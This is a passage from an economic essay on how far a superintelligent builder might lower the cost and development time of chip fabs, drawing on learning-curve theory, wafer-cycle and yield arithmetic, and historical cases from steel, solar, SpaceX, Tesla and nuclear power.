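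Davidson argues against a permanently steeper curve mainly because it would make the AI's advantage per unit grow without limit. With learning rates of 20 percent for people and 40 percent for the AI, the AI learns about 20 times as much per unit as people do over the first tenfold increase in production, and over 7,000 times as much over a thousandfold increase. Davidson sees no reason for the ratio to keep rising.

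The commenter replied that extreme ratios are common when one side understands what it is doing. Modern engineers can build a working rope bridge on the first attempt because they can calculate the load, while an ancient culture might have needed a thousand failures first. Davidson found this persuasive. He suggested that people learned how to learn when they developed the scientific method, and that a superintelligence might make a similar advance and learn 10,000 times as much from each unit. The advance could come as one enormous shift, or gradually enough to look like a steeper learning curve.

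By the end, the two held similar views. At a 20 percent learning rate, a 10,000-fold advantage cuts costs about 19-fold, even if the curve is no steeper afterward. The commenter had also predicted that the slope would differ between car companies, and wartime shipbuilding offers some support. Lafond and colleagues cite a 1945 study in which the rate of cost reduction varied more between yards than between types of ship within a yard, which suggests that management affects how fast an organization learns. But the records cover too few years to show whether the better yards would have kept their lead over many more doublings.

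In the rope bridge example, theory replaces production, since the engineers don't need a bridge to learn from. Human industry does this too. Lafond and colleagues describe research on technologies that improved significantly before anyone sold them. They also describe a study of a chemical company whose costs followed experience most closely for products it had run research projects on.

An AI that learned in simulation would not follow Wright's law in any useful sense, because its costs would depend on how many designs it had simulated. Its learning would be limited by how well the simulation matched the real machine. Engineers can calculate the load on a bridge using well-understood physics, but nobody can yet calculate from first principles how a new light-sensitive coating will behave across thousands of process steps. The builder would have to measure such behavior on real wafers.

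The scanner shows how the three kinds of learner differ. Suppose again that ASML has built 300 and that each costs about $140 million to make. A human company that built 3,000 more at a 20 percent learning rate would cut the cost to about $65 million. An AI that learned ten times as much from each new scanner would cut it to $32 million. Each would first have to build the 3,000 scanners, at a total cost of well over $100 billion. An AI that could simulate the scanner accurately might reach the same design after a few prototypes.

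### Why complicated designs improve slowly

A theory of what determines a learning curve's slope would make the argument over steeper curves easier to settle. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) offers one. In its model, a technology consists of many parts, and engineers improve it by trial and error.

Take a single part with a cost c between 0 and 1. At each attempt, an engineer tries a new version whose cost is a random number in the same range, and keeps it if it is cheaper. The chance that it is cheaper equals c, and on average a cheaper version saves half of c. The expected change per attempt is therefore

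dc/dt = −c × c/2 = −c²/2

The part's cost falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of attempts. Improvements become rarer as the part gets cheaper, so each halving of the cost takes about as many new attempts as the engineer has already made.

Now suppose that the part affects others, so that changing it means changing d parts at once, including itself. The engineer keeps the new versions only if their total cost is lower. All d random numbers have to come out small together, and the chance of that is proportional to cᵈ. This gives

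dc/dt ∝ −cᵈ⁺¹, so c ∝ t^(−1/d)

This is Wright's law with b = 1/d, if the number of attempts grows in proportion to production. The full model also has a parameter γ for how hard it is to find a better version of any one part, which makes b = 1/(γd). The table assumes γ = 1.

| Parts that have to change together (d) | Learning rate | Increase in attempts for a tenfold fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
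| 1 | 50% | 10 times |
| 2 | 29% | 100 times |
| 3 | 21% | 1,000 times |
| 5 | 13% | 100,000 times |
| 10 | 7% | 10 billion times |

With three linked parts, the model gives almost exactly the learning rate that Wright observed. The total number of parts doesn't affect the slope, so a machine with 100,000 parts can improve as fast as one with ten if each part affects the same small number of others.

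In real designs, some parts affect many others and some affect few. An engineer can lower a part's cost by changing that part or another one that affects it, and the change that disturbs the fewest parts works best. The technology as a whole improves at the pace of the part whose best available change disturbs the most parts. In simulations with one such bottleneck, costs stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly.

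The model helps distinguish three kinds of better learner. A builder that makes ten times as many attempts per unit gets Davidson's one-time shift. One that makes its attempts in simulation can learn without building units. The third kind has a steeper learning curve, which requires a lower γ or a lower d, and a superintelligence might achieve both. McNerney and colleagues say that γ depends partly on how effective inventors are, and they expect an intelligent designer to do better than random trials by drawing on science and past designs. If better judgment halved γ in a design with three linked parts, the learning rate would rise from 21 percent to 37 percent, and a tenfold fall in cost would take 32 times as many attempts instead of 1,000 times as many. The model therefore provides a plausible mechanism for the commenter's position.

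It remains a theory. McNerney and colleagues proposed testing it by mapping the links in real technologies and comparing them with past learning rates, but they did not run the test. They also noted that γ is hard to measure separately.

Differences between energy technologies fit the model, though other explanations fit too. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* attributes solar power's sustained high learning rate to simple, standardized panels and installation. Wind turbines are also standardized, but the cost of installing them has hardly changed, apparently because every site is different. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* finds that small units such as solar panels tend to have higher learning rates than large plants such as coal and nuclear stations, which crews build mostly on site and in small numbers. In this respect, a fab building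 is much more like a nuclear station than a solar panel.

The steps in chipmaking also affect one another in many ways. A new light-sensitive coating may need a different dose of light, a different etching recipe and a new correction to the mask, and each of those can affect the layers above. The chipmakers that keep yellow lights in their fabs for fear of lowering their yield are being sensible, because almost any change to the process might affect any other part of it.

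This gives some support to the idea that a superintelligence would prefer simpler supply chains. To reduce d, the builder would have to redesign the process so that each step tolerated changes in the others. Owning every supplier would let the builder change a coating, an etcher and a mask on the same day without negotiating with three companies, but the coating, etcher and mask would still depend on one another physically.

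Such a design would probably cost more at first, because engineers usually link parts to save money. Suppose it costs three times as much as the existing design but reduces the number of linked parts from three to two. By the model's formula, it becomes cheaper once the number of attempts on each design has grown about 730-fold. A human industry that tries a few changes a month might never reach that point, while an AI with a good simulator could reach it before ordering any materials.

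## Experiments, yield and waiting time

Nobody can yet simulate a complete chip process, so engineers have to run wafers to find out how well a process works. An AI might understand each result immediately, but it would still have to wait for the next wafers to be processed.

### One round of process development

Suppose too many chips from a new fab fail their electrical tests. Engineers slice open some of the bad chips, examine them under an electron microscope and check which machines each wafer passed through. They conclude that one etching step removes too much material, so they shorten it, start a new batch of wafers and wait. If the yield doesn't improve, they either blamed the wrong step or caused a new fault while fixing the old one, and they must investigate again.

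SemiAnalysis puts the wafer cycle time at about three months for TSMC's 5-nanometer process and much longer for its 3-nanometer process, which has more steps. According to AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update*, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, warned that because of this longer cycle, 3-nanometer production starting in the second half of 2022 would bring in no revenue until early 2023. The Samsung engineer, whose essay doubts that AI would speed up chipmaking much, says that leading-edge fabs have historically needed one to two years to work through such problems. At three months a round, that allows only four to eight full rounds in sequence.

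A simple formula links yield to the number of defects:

Y = e^(−AD)

Y is the yield, A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Nvidia's H100 covers 8.14 square centimeters, so a yield of 50 percent means 0.085 fatal defects per square centimeter, and 90 percent means 0.013. To raise the yield from 50 to 90 percent, engineers have to eliminate about 85 percent of the defects. If each round eliminates a third of those that remain, they need five rounds, or 15 months. If a better analyst eliminated two-thirds each time, two rounds would be enough.

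Doing the desk work faster helps less. If desk work takes up a fraction f of each round and AI does it s times as fast, the whole round speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If three weeks of a 15-week experimental round are desk work, an AI that does that work ten times as fast shortens the round by a factor of 1.22, and an infinitely fast one by a factor of 1.25. The larger gain comes from choosing better experiments and finding the right fault sooner, because that reduces the number of rounds.

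### Tests that need time or volume

A chip that works today may fail in three years, and chipmakers can't wait three years to find out. They test chips at high temperatures instead, because many kinds of wear speed up by a factor of

exp[(Eₐ/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

Here Eₐ is the energy barrier of the process that causes the wear, k is Boltzmann's constant, and T₁ and T₂ are the absolute temperatures in normal use and in the test. With a typical barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 125°C ages about 78 times as fast as one at 55°C. A test of 1,000 hours, or six weeks, therefore simulates nearly nine years of use. At 150°C the same amount of aging would take less than two weeks, but the extra heat may cause failures that never happen in normal use. An AI that understood those failures could better judge which shortcuts are safe.

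Other faults appear only at high volume. The Samsung engineer warns that a pattern can work on test wafers and then fail when the fab runs 1,000 wafers a day. If a fault affects one wafer in 10,000, a fab has to run about 30,000 wafers for a 95 percent chance of seeing it once. That takes a month at 1,000 wafers a day and more than three years on a pilot line that runs 25 a day. A superhuman engineer might spot the cause before the fault ruins a wafer, but would otherwise have to run just as many wafers to see it.

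Construction also involves waiting. Concrete often takes about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment needs burn-in, which means running it for weeks or months to reveal faults that develop slowly. Concrete is a weak limit, because a month is only 5 percent of the 20 months it takes to get a Taiwanese fab from design to first wafers, and a builder can use precast parts that have hardened elsewhere. Binder allows two weeks for precast concrete to cure, even with AI in charge. Burn-in is harder to avoid for a new kind of machine than for a proven one that has been built many times.

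### The Samsung engineer's forecast

The engineer, who has spent more than three years building AI models for chip manufacturing, assumes an AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed. With this AI, the world's capacity to make advanced chips (7-nanometer generation and newer) would grow by 16.8 to 18.2 percent a year over the next two to three years, compared with 14 percent without it.

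The essay accepts that such an AI could speed up defect analysis, the search for better settings, construction planning and technician training. The remaining limits are physical, because scanners are slow to make and fabs have to run real wafers to improve yield. The engineer also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in computing power.

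The engineer thinks simulation can't replace the wafers, because the steps interact in ways that nobody fully understands. A change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350. Contamination, worn equipment and uneven materials can produce similar faults, and the sensors may miss the signal that would tell them apart. Quantum effects add more uncertainty at the smallest sizes. Some kinds of defect are unknown until production grows, so nobody could have modeled them beforehand.

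Humanoid robots add little to the forecast because fabs are already highly automated. A robot that installs the wrong seal could cause enormous losses, so fabs would test it for months before trusting it. Technicians are scarce, but entry-level training takes only 8 to 10 weeks. Even perfectly reliable robots might raise output by less than 1 percent.

The engineer is 70 to 80 percent confident in the account of today's bottlenecks and much less confident about what AI will be able to do. The growth figures are a guess, partly because companies keep the necessary data secret. The engineer arrived at these figures by raising the baseline forecasts by 20 to 30 percent. Speeding up desk work tenfold would give a similar gain if desk work took up about a fifth to a quarter of the total time.

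The essay lists five developments that would change the engineer's mind. The right-hand column compares them with the situation in late 2026.

| Evidence the engineer would accept | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Simulation that predicts yield without running wafers | Useful for some single steps, not for a whole process |
| ASML going from about 65 EUV scanners a year to over 200 within two years | 110 under study for 2028 |
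| Full-strength concrete in hours instead of weeks | Repair cements harden in hours but cost more |
| A new way to print chips that avoids EUV and scales quickly | Prototypes and slower machines |
| A past case of automation removing the need for physical trials in a complex system | None named in the essay |

The forecast is plausible for the period it covers. A fab takes 20 to 38 months to build, so most of the capacity opening within two or three years is already under construction. After three years, the faster growth rates would add only 8 to 11 percent to the world's advanced capacity, compared with the baseline.

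The engineer's forecast assumes that processes and machines stay as they are today, so it is weak evidence about what a fab might eventually cost. The engineer could be right about the next three years even if fabs cost a tenth as much in twenty years.

### Measured results so far

To test how well algorithms could develop an etching process, researchers at the toolmaker Lam Research built a simulated etcher and had engineers and algorithms search for settings that would produce a deep, narrow hole of the right shape (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023, *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*). They charged $1,000 for each recipe (one combination of settings) and another $1,000 for each batch of recipes, in line with real costs.

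The best engineer reached the target for $105,000. The algorithms started with no information about etching, and only 13 of their 300 attempts cost less than that. They did much better when the engineer made the early choices and an algorithm then did the fine-tuning. The best combination had a median cost of $52,000.

Halving the cost probably did not halve the wait, because the algorithms tested one recipe at a time, while the engineers tested four per batch on average. At that rate, $105,000 would pay for about 21 batches. If the engineer had spent the first $20,000 on four batches, the other $32,000 would have paid for 16 single tests, making 20 rounds in all.

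Newer AI models start with the general knowledge that those algorithms lacked. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, gave OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 control of a simulated machine for atomic layer deposition, which builds a film by exposing the wafer to two gases in turn. In each cycle, the film stops growing if the doses are long enough, and the agent had to find the shortest doses that reach this point. It needed about 5 to 26 trials on average and reported success in all but one run.

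Some of those successes were premature. When GPT-5 started with doses much too short for a slow process, it stopped at 86 percent of full growth on average. The answers also varied a lot between runs. Both models are old, but the task had only two settings to adjust, far fewer than a complete chip process.

Some experiments can be run in software. *VPEvolve* (2026) describes an AI agent that develops recipes for the software that corrects the pattern on a mask. The agent edits a recipe, runs a commercial tool, checks the errors and tries again, running the tool ten times for each case. It gets results without waiting for a wafer, but the tool's predictions still have to match the results on real wafers.

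*Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Leeftink, Doll and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that adjusted 11 settings on a real industrial machine, which cuts a finished wafer into chips with three passes of a laser. After each trial, the algorithm updated a statistical model of the results and chose the next settings. Because testing a chip's strength means breaking it, the algorithm first used quick optical checks to rule out settings that cracked or chipped the wafer.

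The search took about three weeks and four wafers. A process engineer typically gets two to four weeks and two or three wafers, so the algorithm saved expert labor but no time. It found a slightly better process, which cut wafers at a rate of 3.25 an hour, compared with 3.01 for the engineer's process. After an engineer refined the algorithm's process, it reached 4.03 wafers an hour, with chips of similar strength.

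The algorithm ran 174 trials, three at a time. If each round had taken three months, as a full trip through an advanced fab does, the search would have lasted more than 14 years. So methods that work well on one machine are not enough to develop a whole process unless the builder can get results sooner.

Developing a chip process is more like biology than mathematics in how hard it is to check an answer. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that a computer can check a proposed answer in mathematics at almost no cost, while a laboratory test in biology is slow and costly and settles only part of the question.

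*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found that AI saves scientists nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44 percent of the 637 scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments, and 41 percent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The scientists came from online panels, which may have overrepresented heavy users of AI (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*).

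Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions. In its economic model's scenarios, which are not forecasts, today's AI could double research output in statistics and computer science, and automating every non-physical step could raise it as much as 15- or 16-fold, according to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

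Robots can do some of that laboratory work. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes automated laboratories that work around the clock on subjects from batteries to cancer therapies. But the Stanford researcher James Zou told Hall that existing ones are expensive and handle few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry. Fabs have an advantage here because they are already automated.

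### Shorter rounds

Wafers in a fab spend most of their time waiting in front of machines, according to EmbeddedRelated, a website for engineers. EUV exposure takes less than ten minutes in total for a 3-nanometer wafer, at 16 seconds for each of the 30 to 35 exposures that SemiAnalysis expected.

Queues grow long because fabs keep their expensive machines busy. In the simplest queueing model, if a machine is busy for a fraction u of the time and needs s hours per job, the average job takes

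s / (1 − u)

hours, including the wait. At 90 percent use, a job takes ten times as long as the processing alone, and at 50 percent only twice as long. By this formula, a wafer that takes 90 days in a busy fab would take 18 days in a half-idle one. The builder would need 1.8 times as many machines for the same output, but it could save most of that expense by letting only the test wafers skip the queue. Fabs already give some urgent wafers priority.

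The table combines shorter rounds with better diagnosis, using the earlier example of raising yield from 50 to 90 percent.

| Remaining defects eliminated per round | Rounds | At 90 days per round | At 18 days per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 5 | 15 months | 3 months |
| Two-thirds | 2 | 6 months | 5 weeks |

A real fab is more complicated than this model, and some steps, such as those in furnaces, take hours even when there is no queue. But the example shows that much of the delay comes from how the builder chooses to use machines. A builder with cheap tools could afford to leave more of them idle to shorten the queues.

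Engineers can also run only part of the process. To test an etching recipe, they can deposit the film, print the pattern, etch it and look at the result within days. These partial runs can't show whether a change at step 50 causes trouble at step 350, but they leave fewer questions for the full runs. If better sensors could detect the damage at step 51, engineers also wouldn't have to wait for the finished chip to find it.

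### More experiments at once

*Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down*, a short reply to the argument that physical experiments would hold AI back, points out that a superintelligence could run many experiments in parallel. This works well when the results of one experiment don't determine which one to run next.

Suppose that one of 1,000 steps is faulty and the fab has an alternative version of each. If engineers replaced half of the remaining suspect steps in each round to learn which half contained the fault, they would need ten rounds, or two and a half years at three months a round. They could instead find the fault in one round with ten wafers. Each step would use either its original or its alternative version on each wafer, which allows 1,024 different patterns across the ten. That is enough to give every step its own pattern, so the combination of good and bad wafers would identify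 the faulty step.

This example assumes a single fault, clear results and alternatives that all work. If the fault arises only when two particular steps occur together, engineers must distinguish between about 500,000 possible pairs. Even a perfect design would need at least 19 wafers, and random variation would increase that number. The experiment could still fit in one carrier of 25 wafers. A better experimental design can replace months of waiting with extra wafers if the engineers can list the possible causes in advance.

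According to the same reply, people could learn far more from each experiment than they do. Its example is general relativity, which explained known physics well before anyone specifically confirmed it. Etching is a less promising case because, although the basic physics is known, the result also depends on the condition of the chamber walls, the purity of the gas and what happened to the wafer earlier, all of which someone has to measure.

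### Simulation and simpler processes

Simulation could remove some rounds of experiments. Detailed physical models of the light-sensitive coating are slow to run, according to *Advancements and challenges in inverse lithography technology*, a review of AI methods. For etching, manufacturers widely use simpler models fitted to experimental data. These run fast, but collecting the data still requires wafers, and the models may not work for a new material or machine.

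Neural networks have brought some improvement. *EPreNet* cites one that predicted etching bias, the difference between the printed pattern and the etched one, with an average error below 15 percent, but notes that most such models predict only a few key quantities. *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling*, another review, argues for replacing many physical trials with simulation and AI.

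If a simulator predicts each step of a 1,000-step process correctly 99.9 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it predicts the whole process correctly only 37 percent of the time. At 99.99 percent per step, that rises to 90 percent. An imperfect simulator would still be valuable, because it could rule out bad ideas so that only the best ones are tested on real wafers.

A superintelligent builder could also choose a process whose steps affect one another less, making it easier to predict and quicker to improve. If experiments were slow and tools cheap, the builder might accept larger transistors or extra steps to get such a process.

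*Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* describes a small example, an automated laboratory that grows thin films of gallium oxide. After the laboratory's algorithm found good settings, the researchers extracted a rule that a person could follow. Following it, an experimenter adjusted temperature, power and two gas flows one at a time, and nearly matched the algorithm's best film in 58 runs. Tuning settings separately works only if they don't interact too strongly. A leading-edge chip process has far more settings, and nobody has shown that it can be redesigned so that few of them interact.

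### Growth with a delay

Delays also limit how much an expanding economy gains from cheaper plant. Binder illustrates this with an economy that has one kind of capital and reinvests all its output. Each unit of capital produces κ units of new capital a year, but these take τ years to come into use. The capital stock K therefore grows by

dK/dt = κ × K(t − τ)

If K grows steadily at a rate λ, then K is proportional to e^(λt), and substituting this gives

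λ = κe^(−λτ)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because the machines that start work today come from the smaller economy of τ years ago. The faster the economy grows, the smaller that earlier economy was relative to today's.

Making capital ten times cheaper raises κ tenfold, because the same output buys ten times as much plant. The table gives the resulting annual growth rates.

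| Delay | κ = 1 | κ = 10 | κ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 months | 0.87 | 4.6 | 12.5 |
| 6 months | 0.70 | 2.65 | 5.7 |
| 2 years | 0.43 | 1.10 | 1.96 |

With a six-month delay, making capital ten times cheaper raises the growth rate less than fourfold, from 0.70 to 2.65 per year, which cuts the doubling time from about a year to about three months. Another tenfold fall in cost only slightly more than doubles the growth rate. A builder with extremely cheap plants could therefore still grow much more slowly than their price would suggest.

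The delay τ includes only what every new plant has to repeat, such as construction, commissioning and the first trip of wafers through the line. The builder develops the process only once, and other plants can then copy it. Even human firms can do this quickly, since TSMC aims to start mass production of its 2-nanometer chips at five facilities within a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. Binder assumes that AI could cut the time wafers spend in an advanced fab from 90 days to 30 and shorten commissioning by a similar factor, but counts the time needed to raise yields among the limits that AI can't remove.

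Saving time becomes more valuable as plants become cheaper. With κ at 10, cutting the delay from six months to three raises the growth rate from 2.65 to 3.83. To get the same gain with the six-month delay, the builder would have to cut its capital costs by another factor of 2.6. It might therefore do better to buy spare machines and extra test lines, even though each fab would then cost more.

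## Past falls and rises in the cost of plant

The tenfold fall in the cost of plant assumed in the growth calculation above has few precedents. Many products, such as transistors, have become ten times cheaper, but often the new plants that made them cost more than the ones they replaced. When engineers have tried to make plant cheaper, the results have ranged from a roughly 14-fold fall in equipment cost to a nearly fourfold rise.

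### Steel from scrap

An integrated steelworks makes steel from iron ore. Coke ovens bake coal into coke, a blast furnace uses the coke to strip oxygen from the ore, and another furnace turns the iron into steel. A minimill melts scrap in an electric arc furnace, so it needs neither coke ovens nor a blast furnace. Making steel from ore takes at least 6.6 megajoules per kilogram, while melting scrap takes about 1.4.

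In 2021 the American steelmakers Nucor and US Steel each planned a minimill to make sheet steel. Steel Market Update (2021) put their combined cost at $5.7 billion for 6 million tons of yearly capacity, or $950 per ton. Nucor's first sheet mill, which opened in Crawfordsville, Indiana, in 1989, cost about $270 million for roughly 800,000 tons of yearly capacity. That is about $740 per ton in 2021 prices.

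Few companies build new integrated steelworks, so comparisons are rough. Formosa Plastics' works at Ha Tinh in Vietnam, built in the 2010s, cost more than $10 billion for about 7 million tonnes a year, or at least $1,300 per US ton of annual capacity. That includes a port and a power station, but construction wages are much lower in Vietnam than in the United States. On these figures, a minimill costs a quarter to a half less per ton of capacity, and the gap would probably be wider if both were built in the same country.

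The saving depends on scrap, which is metal that another company's blast furnace has already made. Relying on scrap also limited what minimills could sell. From the 1960s they made mostly reinforcing bars and other simple products, because copper and other impurities in scrap spoil good sheet, and they did not break into the sheet market until 1989. Sheet mills now rely on the cleanest scrap or on pig iron and direct-reduced iron, according to Steel Market Update. Both kinds of iron come from plants that process ore, so another company pays for some of the equipment that the minimill did without.

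A cheaper plant also doesn't guarantee cheaper steel. Triplett and Smith (2019) report that minimills were in the middle of the industry's cost curve, based only on site costs and 2019 raw material prices.

Nucor later tried to eliminate more of the plant with its Castrip machine, which casts molten steel directly into sheet and skips the intermediate rolling mills. Industrial Information Resources' *Nucor Hopes New Casting Technology Is the Wave of the Future* put the cost of the first machine at $150 million and forecast a new generation of mills making about 500,000 tons a year. That would be $300 per ton of annual capacity, but the machine was added to an existing mill, so its price may not cover a complete steelworks. Two decades later, steelmakers had built only a handful of the machines.

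### Solar factories

The largest fall in plant cost was in solar panel manufacturing, which is closely related to chipmaking. A panel factory grows silicon crystals, slices them into wafers, turns the wafers into cells and assembles the cells into modules. Powell, Fu and colleagues (2015) calculated in *The capital intensity of photovoltaics manufacturing* that an American factory doing all of this in 2014 would cost 68 cents per watt of yearly capacity. About 16 percent of that was for buildings, which leaves 57 cents for equipment. A plant to make the purified silicon added 33 cents.

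*中国光伏产业发展路线图（2024-2025 年）* (刘, 江 and colleagues, 2025), the roadmap of China's solar industry association, gives the 2024 cost of each stage in China in its own units, such as yuan per ton of crystal. The table shows these costs in cents per watt, converted using the roadmap's figures for silicon use and panel power and an exchange rate of 7.2 yuan to the dollar.

| Stage | Reported cost in 2024 | Cents per watt of yearly capacity |
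|---|---|---|
| Purified silicon, including buildings | 80 million yuan per 1,000 tons | 2.1 |
| Crystals | 44,000 yuan per ton | 1.1 |
| Wafers | 200,000 yuan per million | 0.3 |
| Cells | 142 million yuan per gigawatt | 2.0 |
| Modules | 49,000 yuan per megawatt | 0.7 |

Equipment from crystal to module cost about 4 cents per watt, one-fourteenth of the cost in the American model of ten years earlier. The cost of the silicon plant per watt fell to one-sixteenth of its earlier level, partly because each watt now needs less silicon.

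Moving to China explains some of this. The International Energy Agency finds that solar, wind and battery factories in the United States and Europe typically cost 70 to 130 percent more per unit of capacity than Chinese ones. If the same gap applied to equipment in 2014, location accounts for a factor of about two. Cells also now produce about 40 percent more power per square meter, which accounts for another factor of 1.4. That leaves a factor of about five for cheaper or faster machines.

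Growth in volume probably accounts for most of the rest of the fall in cost. China made 588 gigawatts of solar modules in 2024, while the whole world had capacity for about 60 in 2013. Chinese firms now supply nearly all the equipment for new lines, and they compete with one another. Volume may also help explain the large difference in cost between the two newest kinds of cell line. Lines for the dominant design, TOPCon, cost 142 million yuan per gigawatt. A rival design has almost the same efficiency but only 3 percent of the market, and its lines cost 322 million. The rival also needs different machines, so volume may not explain the whole difference.

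The fall was faster than the usual learning curve would suggest. Cumulative global solar capacity grew about 12-fold in the decade, which would have cut costs by a little over half at a learning rate of 20 percent. The fall in cost was also well under way before the latest boom. PV Tech's *Solar PV capex trending at US$9 billion annually* reported that spending on new silicon solar factories stayed flat from 2017 to 2019, as new Chinese plants needed much less investment.

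Experts did not expect ordinary silicon technology to become this cheap. Powell and colleagues described solar cells printed from ink as a disruptive possibility, with cell equipment at 6 cents per watt. Conventional cell lines in China now cost a third of that. To show how badly the 2014 methods would scale, Powell's team also estimated that an implausibly large factory, able to make a terawatt of panels a year, would cost $1.01 trillion. By the end of 2025, China had passed a terawatt of capacity at every stage of production, according to figures in pv magazine. At 2024 costs, equipping a terawatt of capacity and building its silicon plants would take about $60 billion.

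Other people bore some of the cost. CSIS's *China’s Solar Industry Is in Upheaval* describes how local governments attracted factories with land, tax breaks and cheap finance, until factories could make more than twice as many panels as the world installed. A factory that runs half the time needs twice the capital per panel it makes. In PV Tech's *The PV Review, 2025* (2025), Gaëtan Masson of an IEA research program also warns of an "epidemic" of module failures, as manufacturers use thinner glass and skimp on testing.

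The owners of these factories gained little from the fall in equipment costs, because panel prices fell just as fast. In 2014, equipment cost about 67 cents per dollar of yearly sales. At the recent module price of 6 cents per watt that Masson mentions, the figure is about 68 cents. A builder that wants panels for its own use gets the full 14-fold saving, but a company that has to pay for its next factory by selling panels may get none of it.

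### Falcon 9 and NASA's cost model

SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, like a chipmaking tool, is a complicated machine that few companies can design. NASA had a model for estimating what such a machine should cost to develop, based on data from past government projects and no commercial ones.

NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) gives a first estimate of $3,977 million for developing the rocket in NASA's usual way. According to SpaceX's account in SpaceNews, the company took it from a blank sheet to its first launch in four years and seven months, for just over $300 million. People often cite the ratio of 13 between these figures as a measure of SpaceX's efficiency.

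Much of that ratio came from bad inputs. NASA staff visited SpaceX and found that the inputs classed some of the rocket's structure as electronics and understated the use of off-the-shelf parts and of designs from the smaller Falcon 1. With corrected inputs, the estimate for the traditional approach fell to $1,383 million, even though it now covered two test rockets instead of one. The table compares this figure with NASA's estimate for a fixed-price contract.

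| Part of the estimate | Traditional contract | Fixed-price contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages and their integration | $900 million | $443 million |
| Contractor's fee | $104 million | none |
| Program support | $94 million | none |
| Contingency | $285 million | none |

Half of the gap comes from items that the fixed-price estimate leaves out. The other half comes from assumptions set in the model, namely that a fixed-price project has no government oversight, stable requirements, an efficient team and few managers. The twofold saving on the rocket itself is therefore partly an assumption. Still, without the $144 million it includes for the two test rockets, the fixed-price estimate is $300 million for development, close to SpaceX's figure. NASA made this estimate after the visit, so the agreement is less impressive than a forecast would have been.

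SpaceX attributed its low costs to a small workforce, little infrastructure and few subcontractors. It estimated that each dollar of work cost $3 to $5 when subcontracted, because of the subcontractor's overhead and profit. Chip toolmakers charge a smaller premium. ASML's customers pay about $2.10 for each dollar it spends on production, although its suppliers also add their own margins.

SpaceX mainly gave up protection against mistakes. A faulty strut destroyed a Falcon 9 in flight in 2015, and another rocket exploded on its launch pad the next year. SpaceX had also paid for some of its learning beforehand. The SpaceNews account gives a broader total of $800 million, which includes five Falcon 1 flights and one Dragon capsule flight.

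### Tesla's car lines and battery plants

Tesla tried to make its Model 3 with far more automation than other carmakers used. It hoped to reach 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017 but took until the end of June 2018. By then, it had torn out a conveyor network that fed parts to the line and removed robots that handled soft or flexible parts poorly, such as a fiberglass mat on the battery pack. Workers assembled some of the cars in a large tent that Tesla put up in a few weeks. In April 2018, Elon Musk wrote that excessive automation had been his mistake. Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein estimated that Tesla had spent about twice as much per unit of capacity as a traditional carmaker.

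In October 2019 Tesla told shareholders that its next factory, in Shanghai, had cost about 65 percent less per unit of capacity than its American production system for the Model 3, and had taken 10 months to build. The plant had a simpler layout and a design that Tesla had already debugged, and it was built at Chinese construction prices. By the IEA's range for other factories, location alone would save 41 to 57 percent. The rest of the saving might come from what Tesla had just learned it could leave out.

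The 2018 failure came from rigid machines. People could pick up a floppy mat and change jobs the day the design changed. A builder whose robots were as adaptable as people could also start in a tent and add specialized machines only where those machines worked.

In September 2020 Tesla promised a larger saving on batteries. It said a set of changes would cut the investment needed for each gigawatt-hour of yearly battery capacity by 69 percent, with about half of the cut coming from the cell factory. Battery makers normally mix the electrode material with a solvent, spread the paste on metal foil and dry it in ovens tens of meters long. Tesla wanted to press dry powder onto the foil, which would eliminate the ovens and the solvent-recovery equipment. It aimed to make 100 gigawatt-hours of cells a year by 2022.

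Tesla made its 100 millionth cell of the new type only in September 2024. At roughly 90 watt-hours each, its output to that point totaled about 9 gigawatt-hours. For years it could make only one of the two electrodes dry. In January 2026 it announced that it was making both that way in Austin. So the dry process works, after more than five years, but Tesla had still not published an investment figure that would confirm the 69 percent.

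Tesla's announced budgets point to a saving of that size. Under the 2014 plan, its Nevada factory would cost about $5 billion and make 35 gigawatt-hours of cells a year, plus battery packs, which is $143 million per gigawatt-hour. In 2023, Tesla said it would spend $3.6 billion in Nevada on a 100-gigawatt-hour cell plant and a truck factory, which is at most $36 million per gigawatt-hour. But that cell plant had not opened by early 2026, so its budget is weak evidence.

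### Nuclear plants

Nuclear plants became more expensive as the industry gained experience. According to the US Congressional Budget Office, American plants begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about $1,300 per kilowatt of capacity, and those begun in 1974 and 1975 cost about $4,800, adjusted for inflation and excluding interest during construction. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle site in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost around $35 billion including financing, or about $16,000 per kilowatt, compared with an original budget of $14 billion.

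Conditions were better in France, where one state-owned utility built dozens of similar reactors. Costs still rose, though by less. The French state auditor put the cost, in 2010 euros, at €1,070 per kilowatt for Fessenheim, which opened in the late 1970s, and €2,060 for Chooz, the first plant of the last series. Civaux, the second plant in that series, cost €1,370. Repeating a design evidently lowered the cost, but each new series was larger and more complicated than the one before.

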